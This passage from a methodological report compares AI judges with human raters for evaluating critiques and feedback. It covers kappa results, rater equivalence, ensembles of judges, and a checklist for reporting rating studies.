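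*MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares human and model judgments of critiques themselves. The researchers' system writes feedback on practice essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Two of the researchers compared 12 pieces of its feedback with human feedback on the same essays and chose the better one on each of five criteria. A third settled their disagreements. The researchers compared the final choices with those of o4-mini, an OpenAI model.

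| Which feedback is better on this criterion? | Kappa, two people | Kappa, AI judge and settled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the essay | .75 | .18 |
| Pointing out weaknesses | .50 | .20 |
| Pointing out strengths | .31 | .31 |
| Being specific and actionable | .80 | .00 |
| Overall help to the student | .53 | .00 |
| Average | .58 | .14 |

The AI judge probably got zeros on the last two criteria because it always chose the system's feedback over the human feedback, as it did in the larger comparison. A judge that always gives the same answer has a kappa of zero, however often it is right. If people had also preferred the system's feedback for 11 of the 12 essays, the judge would have agreed with them 92% of the time and still had a kappa of zero. So the zeros don't show that the judge was usually wrong, but such a judge can't identify the cases where the human feedback was better.

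The other figures are also uncertain, because the study used only 12 essays. If the labels were evenly split, one changed verdict would move kappa by about .17. The human raters had helped to build the system they were judging, and may have agreed partly because they shared an idea of good feedback. The study is good evidence that this judge has a problem, but not a precise estimate of how large the problem is. Newer models may do better. In the study of *Nature* reviews, AI judges agreed with a scientist almost as often as a second scientist did.

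How well AI judges match people also depends on the task. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models' ratings with human ratings in 20 datasets. The models' ratings correlated better with those of non-experts than with those of experts, and better on human-written text than on machine-written text. The datasets contained different tasks, which may explain some of these gaps. Still, it would be risky to assume that an AI judge validated on crowd workers' ratings of ordinary text can replace experts who rate AI-written critiques. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a judge against people on each new task.

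*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) describes a way to express the result of such a check as a number of human raters. The method splits people's ratings of each item into two panels and measures how well a panel of one, two or more raters predicts the majority verdict of the other panel. The judge's "rater equivalence" is the size of the smallest panel that predicts that verdict better than the judge does. A developer could use this number to estimate how many contractors the judge would replace.

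Several different judges are usually better than one. Messing estimated that using a single model instead of three would roughly double the error variance in a test of chatbot safety. In another dataset, single setups (one model with one choice of settings) agreed with the majority of nine people between 66% and 84% of the time, with an average of 76%. Averaging over models and settings raised agreement to 80%, higher than 73% of the single setups achieved.

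The judges' verdicts also varied most on the items they tended to get wrong (correlation −.68 between variation and accuracy). A developer could therefore use the AI judges' verdicts where they agree and send the other critiques to people. People should also check a random sample of the critiques the judges agree on, because models, like human raters, can share a bias.

### Why nine raters agreed almost perfectly

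In Tiwari's study, the ratings of any two of the nine people correlated at .967 on average, and no pair fell below .939. Under the NeurIPS model, two people's ratings of reviews would correlate at about .41 after adjusting for rater severity. These figures imply that the variance from real differences is about 29 times the variance from noise in Tiwari's study and about two-thirds of it in the NeurIPS model.

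Much of the gap probably comes from the answers being rated. They were written by a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and half were 77 characters or shorter. The 100 questions fell into five categories, including factual knowledge and mathematics. A rater can often see at once that a short factual answer is wrong. Some answers were probably fine and others nonsense, which makes a high correlation much easier to reach.

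The raters also judged each answer directly, so they did not have to check a critic's objection or look for flaws the critic had missed. Even so, .967 is unusually high for a set that includes open-ended writing. Tiwari describes the raters as independent but does not say how they were chosen or trained, so shared training could explain part of the result.

### What a critique-rating study should report

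Researchers often leave out the information needed to judge their ratings. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a 2021 review in which only 18% of 135 papers included any analysis of agreement. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, includes a checklist for human evaluations that covers the questions, the raters' qualifications, the size of the effect and the quality of the ratings. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) warns that common designs, such as three workers and 100 items, are often too small. It also calls for raw data and for statistical models that allow for differences among raters and among items.

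For ratings of critiques, a useful report would include:

- the exact questions and instructions, what the raters knew about the subject, and whether they could see a reference flaw or who had written each critique
- how the researchers assigned raters to tasks and critics, and whether the same person rated the critiques being compared
- the raw ratings, including ties, with an anonymous code for each rater, task, critique and session
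- percent agreement and a chance-corrected coefficient for each question, along with how often raters used each label
- the size of the difference between critics, with a confidence interval that allows for the choice of both raters and tasks, and the calculation behind the sample size
- how often raters repeated their own verdicts after a delay, at least for a subset of critiques
- the results of at least one check that does not depend on agreement, such as planted flaws or padded critiques
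- for any AI judge, the exact model and instructions, its consistency between runs, and its agreement with people on the same kind of critique
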